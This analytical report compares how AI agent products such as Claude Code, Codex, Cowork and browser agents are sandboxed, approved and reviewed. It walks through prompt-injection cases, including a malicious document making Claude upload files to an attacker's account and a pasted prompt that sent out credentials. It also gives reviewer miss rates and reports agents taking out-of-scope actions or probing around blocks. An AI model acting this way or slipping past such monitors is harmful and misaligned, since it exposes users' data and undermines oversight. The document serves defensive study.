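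The same tool can also fall under different rules in different deployments. When a company runs Claude Desktop with a model served by another provider, web fetch requests come from the user's device, and Anthropic applies the company's egress allowlist to them. Search that runs at the provider remains exempt. The same allowlist would therefore affect page fetching differently than it does in a deployment where Anthropic serves the model.

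Connectors raise the same problem on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI tells customers who host their own sandboxes that some connectors reach the network from the customer's environment, while remote connectors reach it from OpenAI's service. The customer's firewall can block only connections that start in the customer's environment, so determining what an agent can send out requires knowing where each tool's requests start.

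### What an approved domain permits

Even traffic that goes through the proxy to an approved site can carry data out. Anthropic learned this from an outside report about Cowork. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own API, `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without it. But that API also lets customers upload files, and anyone can become a customer. A malicious document in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the destination was on the allowlist.

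Anthropic now describes the allowlist, which it had thought of as a filter on destinations, as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves everything a program can do there. For instance, approving GitHub so that an agent can download code may also let it publish code under any account whose credentials it holds. A useful check for each entry is whether an attacker could receive data through that site, which can be possible even when the site is reputable.

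Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the session's own token, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, to the server, a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer.

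Anthropic describes this check only for Cowork's virtual machine, in an account from May 2026, before most new Cowork tasks moved to the cloud. The default list for claude.ai's containers also includes `api.anthropic.com`, and it's unclear whether a similar check protects them. There is a similar question about OpenAI's sample settings for its own staff, which approve every address under `openai.com`. Those settings also tie Codex logins to the company's workspace, but that doesn't necessarily control which account a script uses.

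The fix is hard to apply to other companies' sites. Anthropic knows which token a Cowork session should carry and controls both the product and the API. A firm that lets its agent reach GitHub would need a proxy that decrypts the traffic and recognises the firm's own credentials.

Some other tools also handle credentials at the proxy, but for a different purpose. With OpenAI's shell tool, the model and the container see only a placeholder such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate component inserts the real key in requests to approved destinations. Claude Code can do the same for sandboxed commands if the user turns on an experimental feature that decrypts traffic at the proxy. However, if the user gives a pattern for finding the secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code on Linux leaves the real file readable by default.

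Placeholders stop a hijacked agent from stealing a key. They wouldn't have prevented the Cowork upload, because the attacker supplied the key. They also don't stop an agent from misusing the real key on a site where the proxy inserts it.

Developers can also narrow the access each grant gives. Codex cloud's limit on request types restricts what an agent can do at a site, and Claude Code's automatic mode can open a host for one command and close it when the command finishes. That command could still upload to the approved host while it runs, but other commands couldn't use the same access.

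### The February 2026 exercise

In the February exercise, an employee pasted a colleague's malicious prompt into Claude Code. Anthropic found that Claude sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. That rate is for one well-made prompt, so it is weak evidence of how often attacks succeed in general.

In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's defences. These figures may not be directly comparable with the exercise's result, because Anthropic doesn't name the model it used there, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that the instruction in the exercise came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing.

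Anthropic's conclusion that only limits in the environment could have stopped the theft may be slightly too strong. A reviewer that judges the action could reject sending credentials to an unknown server, whoever asked for it, and OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex checks for data theft and credential probing. But OpenAI lets that reviewer approve some high-risk actions that the user has sufficiently authorised. A pasted prompt can look like authorisation, whereas a network block applies whether or not the action seems authorised.

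After the exercise, staff shared the prompt on Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's internal agents read Slack and could pick the prompt up, so the team added a marker to the thread to detect this.

The same prompt would have been much more likely to succeed under some products' defaults than others. In claude.ai, Claude's container wouldn't have held the employee's credentials file. In Codex cloud, the agent would have had neither the configured secrets nor a network connection. In Claude Code with the sandbox off, no network rule would have blocked the attempt.

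Turning the sandbox on might not have stopped the attack. Sandboxed commands can still read credential files unless the user has blocked them, and in manual mode Claude Code would have needed the employee's approval to connect to the new address. The employee already believed the request was genuine and might well have approved. Codex on the command line has the same weakness, since it starts offline but lets the user approve network access when a command needs it. A strict allowlist would have blocked the connection with no option to approve it, unless the attacker's address was on the list.

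## Who approves an agent's actions

Many of the limits on an agent's file and network access don't apply if someone approves an exception. Codex has separate settings for its sandbox and its approval policy, which makes it easy to see how one affects the other.

### The same approval setting in different sandboxes

OpenAI lists three common approval policies for Codex. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks for approval before running any command outside a set it treats as safe. Under `on-request`, it works inside the sandbox without asking and requests approval when it needs to act outside it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask for approval.

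The risk of `never` depends on the sandbox mode. If the owner of the invoices chooses it in read-only mode, Codex can read the invoices and state the total in its reply, but it can't save a summary. If Codex can write to the folder, it can save the summary or overwrite an invoice, but its commands still have no network connection. With full access, it could find the forgotten mail password, email the summary and delete the folder, all without a prompt. OpenAI suggests combining `never` with read-only mode for automated jobs and advises against combining it with full access.

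The meaning of the `on-request` approval policy also depends on Codex's write access. In read-only mode, Codex has to ask before it edits a file or runs a command. With write access to the folder, it asks only before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network, so the user sees fewer prompts.

Claude Code's sandbox has a similar effect. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. The remaining prompts mostly concern actions that cross the sandbox's boundary, so they are more worth reading. The figure only measures interruptions, though, and a sandboxed command can still delete the working folder without a prompt.

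### How carefully people read the prompts

Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's May 2026 account, and 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove people have stopped paying attention. But Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests they consider a plan more carefully than a single command.

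To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. Claude Code's automatic review blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, but they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. The share who caught the dangerous command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect fatigue. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the quickest to click.

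Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had a rule pre-approving some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no sandbox or approvals.

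Approval rules can be narrow enough to cover only specific commands. OpenAI's sample settings for its staff let Codex view and list proposed code changes on GitHub without asking, but don't extend that permission to other GitHub commands.

### Programmers and office workers

Anthropic considers manual approval workable for programmers, but less suitable for the office workers who use Cowork. It gives the example of `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and all the folders inside it. A bookkeeper asked to approve that command has little basis for deciding whether to allow it.

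Testers in a coding study missed most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that expertise isn't enough to catch them. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way requires someone to notice that the agent has gone off course.

Office workers can still judge some actions well. The owner of the invoices knows better than a programmer whether a summary of them should go to a particular address. An approval prompt that shows the recipient and the attachment would probably get a more useful answer than one that shows the command for sending the message.

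### How automatic review works

Claude Code and Codex can both send approval requests to a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, the harness first applies the user's permission rules. Most file reading and most edits in the project folder then go ahead without review, and the second model, a classifier, judges nearly everything else, including shell commands. Claude Code does not apply very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script, because they would let risky commands skip the classifier.

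Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Anything it flags goes to the second stage, which reasons about the action before deciding. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

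The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removes the results because a web page or file might contain a prompt injection. But the classifier may then lack facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels a job by number, the classifier can't determine whose job it was.

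Codex's version, Auto-review, handles requests that would otherwise go to the user, mostly requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Users have to turn it on. Its reviewer does receive tool results and can run its own read-only checks.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

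In Codex, the sandbox still limits actions that the reviewer never examines. Claude Code has no such limits when its sandbox is off, so the same mistake by a reviewer could do more damage there.

### Error rates

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 20 of which are overeager. At the rates Anthropic published, the classifier would block about 17 of the 20 and miss the other 3. It would also block about 40 of the 9,980 harmless actions, so roughly 70% of its blocks would be mistakes.

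The estimate of 3 is uncertain because the 17% comes from only 52 real actions. A 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, or 2 to 6 of the 20.

False alarms also make it hard to judge the reviewer by how often it blocks something. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a team at the payroll company Gusto reports a denial in about 10% of sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

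The companies' other tests give lower miss rates, though on different kinds of action:

| What the reviewer judged | Reviewer | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | Claude Code | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Claude Code | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands from the tester study | Claude Code | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety organisation | Claude Code | 12%, then 7% after fixes |
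| Synthetic overeager actions | Codex | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | Codex | 0.7% |

Anthropic hasn't published a new result on the same 52 actions, so the newer figures for Claude Code don't show that the original 17% has fallen. The Apollo result is better evidence of progress because part of it comes from attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Of those attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed.

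Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) doesn't clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

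*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous. In one task, the user asked for stale files to be removed from a range of experiments, but according to the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files. The reviewer approved the agent's attempt to delete someone else's.

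The reviewer in Claude Code approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions, the one in Codex 93%, and the one in Qwen Code 80%. Each reviewer judged only its own agent's actions, so these figures can't be used to rank the products. They also partly reflect how ambiguous the requests were, since 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool result, though a cautious reviewer might still have stopped to ask.

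The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code and 20–26% for Codex, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with the clearer instructions, none of them tried anything out of scope in 384 runs. Users may not write instructions this complete, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key.

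A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's reviewer, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer the second-stage requests and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Giving the reviewer tool results did help once the rules were explicit, cutting misses on job cancellations from 60% to 4% in a common test modelled on Qwen Code's reviewer. Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results therefore has a measurable downside, although Yang and colleagues didn't test what happens when those results contain an attack.

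Codex's remaining errors had another cause. In one run with explicit rules, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium risk, and approved 16 of them.

Users can limit an agent's actions by telling it what not to do. Claude Code's classifier treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block that action, but Anthropic warns that the limit can be lost when the harness shortens a long conversation. A permission rule that denies the action lasts longer.

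### When nobody is there to ask

If the owner schedules Claude Code to summarise new invoices every Friday night, nobody will be there to approve the email. In the default manual mode, the harness would deny the call. The owner could write a rule that allows the email tool, but without restrictions it would also allow messages to strangers.

Another mode, `dontAsk`, denies any action that would otherwise cause a prompt, which suits jobs whose permitted actions the developer has listed in advance. Auto mode can also run unattended. Normally it returns to manual prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total. Unattended runs usually have no one to prompt, so Anthropic originally ended them when they reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code still refuses the blocked action but lets the run continue, so an agent can keep looking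 for a way around the block.

Some prompts have a time limit in case the user has walked away. If a terminal session is in auto mode and Claude tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, the user has two minutes to respond before Claude Code denies the command.

In Codex, an unattended job with approvals set to `never` gets neither human nor automatic review, because it makes no approval requests. Its safety depends on the sandbox and on which actions the model refuses to take.

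Applications built on Anthropic's Agent SDK can include a function that answers approval requests. If the customer's organisation requires approval for a connector tool, Anthropic sends every call to that tool to this function, even in the mode that skips other checks. But the developer writes the function, so it could show the request to a person or approve everything.

Developers who use another harness may start with even fewer built-in controls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven coding harnesses. The simplest, Mini-SWE-Agent, limits only an agent's costs and number of steps, while Codex combines rules, an AI reviewer and a sandbox.

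### Permissions for connectors

A connector acts in an outside service, so a sandbox on the user's computer can't limit what it does there. Claude's connectors have three settings for tools: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Company administrators can apply any of these to everyone, and Anthropic says individual users can't override the restrictions. An administrator could let Claude search and summarise email but block it from sending any.

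Blocking an action is closer to containment than to approval, because no reviewer or tired user can grant an exception. If the owner's firm blocked sending through the Gmail connector, a hidden instruction in an invoice couldn't make Claude use it to forward bank statements, but Claude might still try another route, such as the browser.

Anthropic also limits each connector to what the user's own account can open, but a finance director's account may open a great deal. When several people share a channel with Claude, it asks each person's permission before it first uses their connectors for a task. Other people in the channel can't use those connectors through Claude.

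When an organisation has set a connector tool to "ask", Claude Code in auto mode sends the request to the user without consulting the classifier. Codex always requires approval for a connector tool labelled as destructive, but this rule depends on the connector's maker labelling the tool correctly. The maker of a remote connector can also change how the connector behaves after the user has approved it, so Anthropic recommends first testing connectors from outside its reviewed directory on fake data.

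### Settings that took effect too early

An approval prompt can't protect users if code runs before it appears, as happened with the three Claude Code flaws involving untrusted project folders. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its settings with the same suspicion as a request from the internet.

The fix makes the trust prompt more important, because a project's hooks can run once the user accepts it. The prompt gives little protection to a user who accepts it out of habit.

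Claude Code also ignores project settings that would turn on auto mode or skip approvals, so someone who shares a code repository can't use its settings file to switch off other people's approval prompts entirely. A project can still select `acceptEdits` mode, which lets Claude change, move and delete most files in the working folder without asking.

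## Browser agents and the user's logged-in accounts

A browser agent can do serious harm without running any code. Suppose Claude in Chrome is reading supplier invoices in the owner's Drive, and one contains a hidden instruction to send the owner's bank statements to a stranger. To follow it, the agent would open the Gmail tab, search for the statements, click "Forward", type an address and click "Send". Nothing on the disk changes, and the browser contacts only sites the owner wants the agent to use.

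A sandbox around shell commands doesn't help here, because the agent isn't running any. A network allowlist doesn't help much either, because it has to include Gmail for the task to work, and many browser tasks need sites that nobody could list in advance.

A browser agent can act in an account the user is signed in to without knowing the password. When someone signs in to a site, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request so that the site recognises the user. The browser sends the same cookie whether the agent or the user clicks, so a site such as Gmail can't easily tell which of them acted.

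Browsers isolate websites from one another. Under the same-origin policy, a script from one origin (roughly, one site address) can't read what another origin shows the user. But an agent, like a person, can read one page and type what it learned into another without any script breaking this rule. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, warns that a hijacked agent with no limits on where it goes could in effect bypass this isolation.

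Attackers can also put their instructions in many places. Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts. Parker, who works on Chrome's security team, adds user reviews, which a stranger can post on a site the user trusts.

### Which accounts the agent starts with

OpenAI has replaced its browser agents several times. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said that Atlas, its separate browser, would stop working on 9 August 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now lists that product as unavailable too, and directs users to ChatGPT Work. The agent in ChatGPT Work has a "cloud browser" that runs on a remote computer. OpenAI also offers a built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app and an extension that lets Codex use the person's own Chrome. Google's equivalent is Gemini in Chrome, and Google Cloud calls the feature that acts on web pages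 "Chrome auto browse".

These products differ most in which accounts they start out signed in to. Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and the Codex extension work in a browser where the user is probably already signed in to many sites. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* suggests using the extension for LinkedIn, Salesforce, Gmail and internal company tools, and the in-app browser for public pages. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the built-in browser keeps its own state, so signing in to a site in Chrome doesn't sign the agent in.

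OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the cloud browser also starts with none of the user's cookies, saved passwords or open tabs. In July 2026, OpenAI limited it to public sites that needed no sign-in or payment. Notebookcheck reported that it accepted sign-ins by August. It now stays signed in for later tasks until the session expires or the user clears the site's data, so a user who signs in to webmail for one task may leave the mailbox open to the next. After a few months of regular use, the cloud browser could have access to many of the same accounts as the user's own browser.

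According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, Atlas had a logged-out mode in which the agent used no existing cookies. The agent also paused on some sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching. Willison objected that Atlas's main defence seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. The cloud browser can't depend on that because it keeps working after the user closes the computer, pausing only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

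For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. This works much like a logged-out mode, but the user has to create the profile and remember to use it.

Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension to manage financial accounts or access work accounts with sensitive company data. The invoice task arguably involves both, but OpenAI lists reconciling invoices and updating accounting records among its example tasks for the cloud browser.

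### Limits on which sites the agent can use

Claude in Chrome currently has two side panels that handle site permissions differently. In the classic panel's manual mode, Claude proposes a plan listing the sites it will use and must ask again before going to any other site. The newer panel runs as a Cowork session and has no such plan. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, and the user can allow that action once or allow everything on the site. In the default automatic mode, Claude decides where to go, and an automated check reviews each action.

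The panel a user gets depends on their plan and, for Enterprise customers, on whether an administrator has enabled Cowork in the cloud. Two people could therefore run the same extension with the same model, but only one would approve a list of sites in advance.

Anthropic blocks two categories of sites in Claude in Chrome, adult sites and known piracy sites. The pilot version also blocked financial services, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Category rules like these wouldn't help with the invoice attack, which happens in webmail. For organisations that have turned on Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law, the extension is off by default. Even after an owner turns it on, Claude can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes the default.

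ChatGPT's cloud browser needs the user's approval before it opens each new site. Users can instead let ChatGPT review each address and request approval only if the address seems unsafe, or they can allow every site, which OpenAI doesn't recommend.

Google's design goes further by having Chrome keep two lists of web origins for each task: those Gemini may read, and those where it may also click and type. When Gemini wants to visit a new origin, a separate model judges whether the origin is relevant to the user's request, and Chrome enforces the decision. The separate model never receives the content of web pages, so an attacker can't address it directly. If a page contains a frame from an origin on neither list, such as an advertisement, Chrome doesn't send the frame's content to Gemini.

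In the invoice task, Gemini might be allowed to read a supplier's billing site and write to the owner's webmail. If the billing site contained hidden instructions to open the owner's bank site, the relevance check should block the visit because the bank is unrelated to the request. Gemini also can't make up a web address that contains stolen data, because Chrome limits links the model writes itself to known, public addresses.

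None of this would stop Gemini from forwarding bank statements already in the mailbox, because it needs write access to the mailbox for the task. As of December 2025, Google had built only a simpler version, which kept a single list of origins where the agent could both read and act. Parker expected Google to adjust the system after seeing how it affected users' tasks.

### Checks before purchases and messages

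When the agent is on a permitted site, the remaining protection is a check on each action. Claude in Chrome screens incoming content for prompt injection, and in automatic mode a classifier reviews every action before it runs. Google also uses a classifier to detect injections, and a model called the User Alignment Critic rejects actions that don't serve the user's goal.

The two action checks get different information. Google's critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the page itself, so that a malicious page can't influence it. Parker acknowledges that this leaves the critic with less context. Anthropic's check can use the latest screenshot, which may help it detect an email going to the wrong person but could also contain the attacker's text.

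| | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT cloud browser | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts at the start | The user's signed-in accounts | None | The user's signed-in accounts |
| Opening a new site | Asks on financial sites; blocks adult and piracy sites | Asks by default | Checks relevance; asks on sensitive sites such as banks |
| Making a purchase | Prohibited | Asks the user | Asks, or has the user finish |
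| Sending a message | Automated check, in the newer panel's default mode | Asks if it treats the message as consequential | Tries to ask the user |

The actions Anthropic prohibits Claude from taking include making purchases, creating accounts and "completing instructions from emails or web content". Anthropic doesn't explain how it enforces each prohibition. If software could reliably enforce the last one, it would rule out prompt injection, so at least that prohibition probably depends on the model's training and the classifiers, which can fail.

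Anthropic is also inconsistent about the mode that skips approvals. It says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but also that entering sensitive information requires explicit permission in every mode.

OpenAI designed ChatGPT to ask the user for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal or other real-world commitment. This clearly covers payments. An email to a bookkeeper is also hard to take back, but OpenAI's examples don't include one, so it's hard to predict whether ChatGPT would ask before sending it. Parker writes that Gemini "will try to pause" before it sends a message, which suggests that a model makes that decision too. Chrome's confirmation before banking and medical sites is more predictable because Chrome compares the site's address with a fixed list.

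A confirmation prompt also has to show the details an attacker could change. The owner asked for an email, so a prompt that omitted the recipient would seem normal even if the attacker had changed the address. People who see many such prompts may stop reading them, as Claude Code's users did.

### Passwords, sessions and tokens

All three developers try to keep passwords away from the model. Claude in Chrome can work with the password manager 1Password, which fills in the login directly. Chrome asks the user before it signs in through Google Password Manager, and Gemini has no direct access to the stored passwords. In ChatGPT's cloud browser, the user types the password into a form that sends it straight to the remote browser. Before ChatGPT shows the form, another model checks the request for signs of phishing.

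These measures stop a hijacked agent from copying the password for an attacker to use later. They don't protect the signed-in session, which is why Notebookcheck argued that the password isn't the main problem. A mailbox can also give access to other accounts. In OpenAI's example of prompt injection, an agent checks the user's email while planning a dinner, reads a malicious comment on a website, and sends the attacker a password-reset code from Gmail.

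In Cowork's original design, the user's credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the virtual machine received only a token that worked for one session and had narrower rights than the user. According to Anthropic, the token can also be revoked without affecting the user's own access. If an attacker took over the virtual machine, the stolen token would be less useful than the user's login and would stop working once Anthropic or the user revoked it.

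A cookie usually gives whoever holds it the same rights on a site as the user. The user can't give Claude in Chrome a Gmail session that allows reading but not sending, although an administrator can set up the Gmail connector that way. This is a good reason to follow OpenAI's advice to prefer a connected app over the cloud browser when the app can do the job. Website-specific tools inside a browser don't necessarily allow such limits. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes tools that act through the user's signed-in session and warns that they may allow actions the page itself doesn't offer.

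Cowork can now use Claude in Chrome. When it does, the session has access to the browser's logins, even though Cowork keeps credentials away from the code it runs. Anthropic hasn't decided whether an agent should have its own identity or act with the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

### Attack success rates by surface

The published success rates below are all for Claude models. Google also measures success rates to judge changes to Gemini in Chrome, but Parker gives no figures.

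Tests on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much the surface can matter. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attacks failed in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. When the model used a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. This kind of computer use can involve any program on the screen, so it overlaps with browser use but isn't the same.

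The table's coding figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from Digital Applied (2026), which took them from Anthropic's system card, the report published with a new model. The table notes the safeguards where they were reported with the figure.

| Surface | Model | Size of test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | 0% without safeguards |
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
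| Coding | Fable 5 | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 1 attempt | 17.8% without safeguards |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts | 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with |
| Browser | Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% without safeguards, 1.4% with |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | Not stated | Under 0.08% with safeguards |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |

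The tests in this table differ, so the table alone is not a sound basis for ranking the surfaces. For example, Opus 4.8 may have a worse coding result than the older Opus 4.6 because it faced harder attacks. Comparisons within one model and one test are safer. For Opus 4.5 in the browser, Anthropic found that safeguards prevented more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. For Opus 4.6 in computer use, they prevented only about a quarter after 200 attempts. Safeguards that work well on one surface may therefore not work as well on another.

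Prompt injection attacks on browser agents now succeed much less often in tests. In the Claude in Chrome pilot, safeguards cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% rate for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios, citing the July 2026 system card. If those scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, a true rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with no successes.

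Anthropic also reported gains over Opus 4.8 in coding and computer use. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model's results were similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. The July results aren't Anthropic's latest, because its November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 has a further section on prompt injection, according to the contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

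### Why repeated attempts matter

Gray Swan's earlier results for Opus 4.7 (about 0.1% on one attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts) come from a general test of agents, not a browser test.

An attacker benefits from trying again, even without adapting. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1% and 100 attempts, that is about 9.5%. The measured 5–6% is lower, but the 0.1% is rounded, so the difference may not mean much.

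The gap is clearer for the older Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. The formula predicts about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. A likely explanation is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. The attacker soon succeeds in the easy ones, and further attempts on the rest mostly fail. That helps the defender on average, but a real attacker can choose an easy scenario.

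In Gray Swan's newer 15-attempt test, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. The Opus 4.7 figures come from a different benchmark, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.7.

Anyone can subscribe to Claude and practise attacks on their own copy of the extension, then publish only the version that works. Without that practice, an attacker who targets one person's browser may get only a few attempts and may never find out why they failed. A single product review or advertisement can also reach many people at once. If an attack worked on 0.08% of visits, a page that 100,000 agents read would hijack about 80 of them, each with access to a different person's accounts.

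## How the same model behaves when the product around it changes

Most published safety tests send a prompt straight to a model and score the reply, as Gringras points out in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026). Using such a test to predict how a browser agent or a coding tool will act assumes that the model's good conduct carries over from one harness to another. One reason to doubt this is that the harness supplies much of the text the model reads, and the model's next step depends on that text. For example, Opus 5 handles harmful requests differently on claude.ai and through the API.

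Four studies from 2026 kept the models the same and changed the harness. Their results differ on how much the harness matters, probably because the studies tested different kinds of conduct.

### How the studies worked

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested whether four GPT models would refuse 50 harmful chemistry requests, first on their own and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They sent each request as written, in two disguised forms, and through an adaptive attack, which keeps rewriting the request in response to the model's replies. They used GPT-5.5 to judge whether the replies gave harmful help.

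*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents by combining 11 models with five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, in 51 pairings. Each of its 212 tasks contains a trap, such as an unsafe software package or a misleading instruction in a project file, and a program checks whether the agent caused harm. A task counts towards an agent's score only if the agent completed a harmless version of it in all four attempts, so an agent can't seem safe just because it is incompetent. If any of the four runs of a task causes harm, the task is marked as harmful, so the harm rates are higher than the risk in a single run.

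*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose assistants in the OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes harnesses. In each of its 128 cases, the user makes a legitimate request, and an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent handles during the task. Four models ran in all three harnesses and two others only in OpenClaw, for a total of 14 configurations.

Gringras tested how six models answer questions, rather than how they act, and analysed 60,112 answers on bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds (a scaffold is the part of a harness that organises the model's work). The first scaffold let the model reason in steps and use simple tools, the second added a critic, and the third split the question into parts and combined the answers.

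### Large changes in conduct

In Lee and colleagues' adaptive attack, GPT-5.5 gave harmful help on 2% of the requests when it ran alone and on 38–60% inside the five harnesses.

The 2% may make the gap look larger than it is. The adaptive attack should be the hardest to resist, but GPT-5.5 alone gave harmful help on 26% of requests when Lee and colleagues simply rephrased them in the past tense. They ran the adaptive attack only once on each configuration because of its cost, so nobody knows how much its results would vary. A sturdier comparison assumes that the attacker uses whichever of the four approaches worked best:

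| Model | Harmful help when alone | Harmful help inside the five harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | 52–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 36% | 36–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 16% | 18–30% |

On this measure, the harnesses roughly double GPT-5.5's rate rather than multiplying it by 20 or 30. That is still a large change for a model with the same weights.

Some harnesses weakened refusals even when the request was not disguised. Without a harness, GPT-5.2 gave harmful help on 2% of the plain requests. The rate rose to 20% in the ChemToolAgent harness, 24% in Biomni and 72% in DrugAgent. DrugAgent also cut the model's accuracy on ordinary science questions from 62% to 28%, so it may just be a poor fit for the model. But ChemToolAgent and Biomni improved accuracy while weakening refusals, so a developer who checked only whether they made the model more useful would have missed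 the problem.

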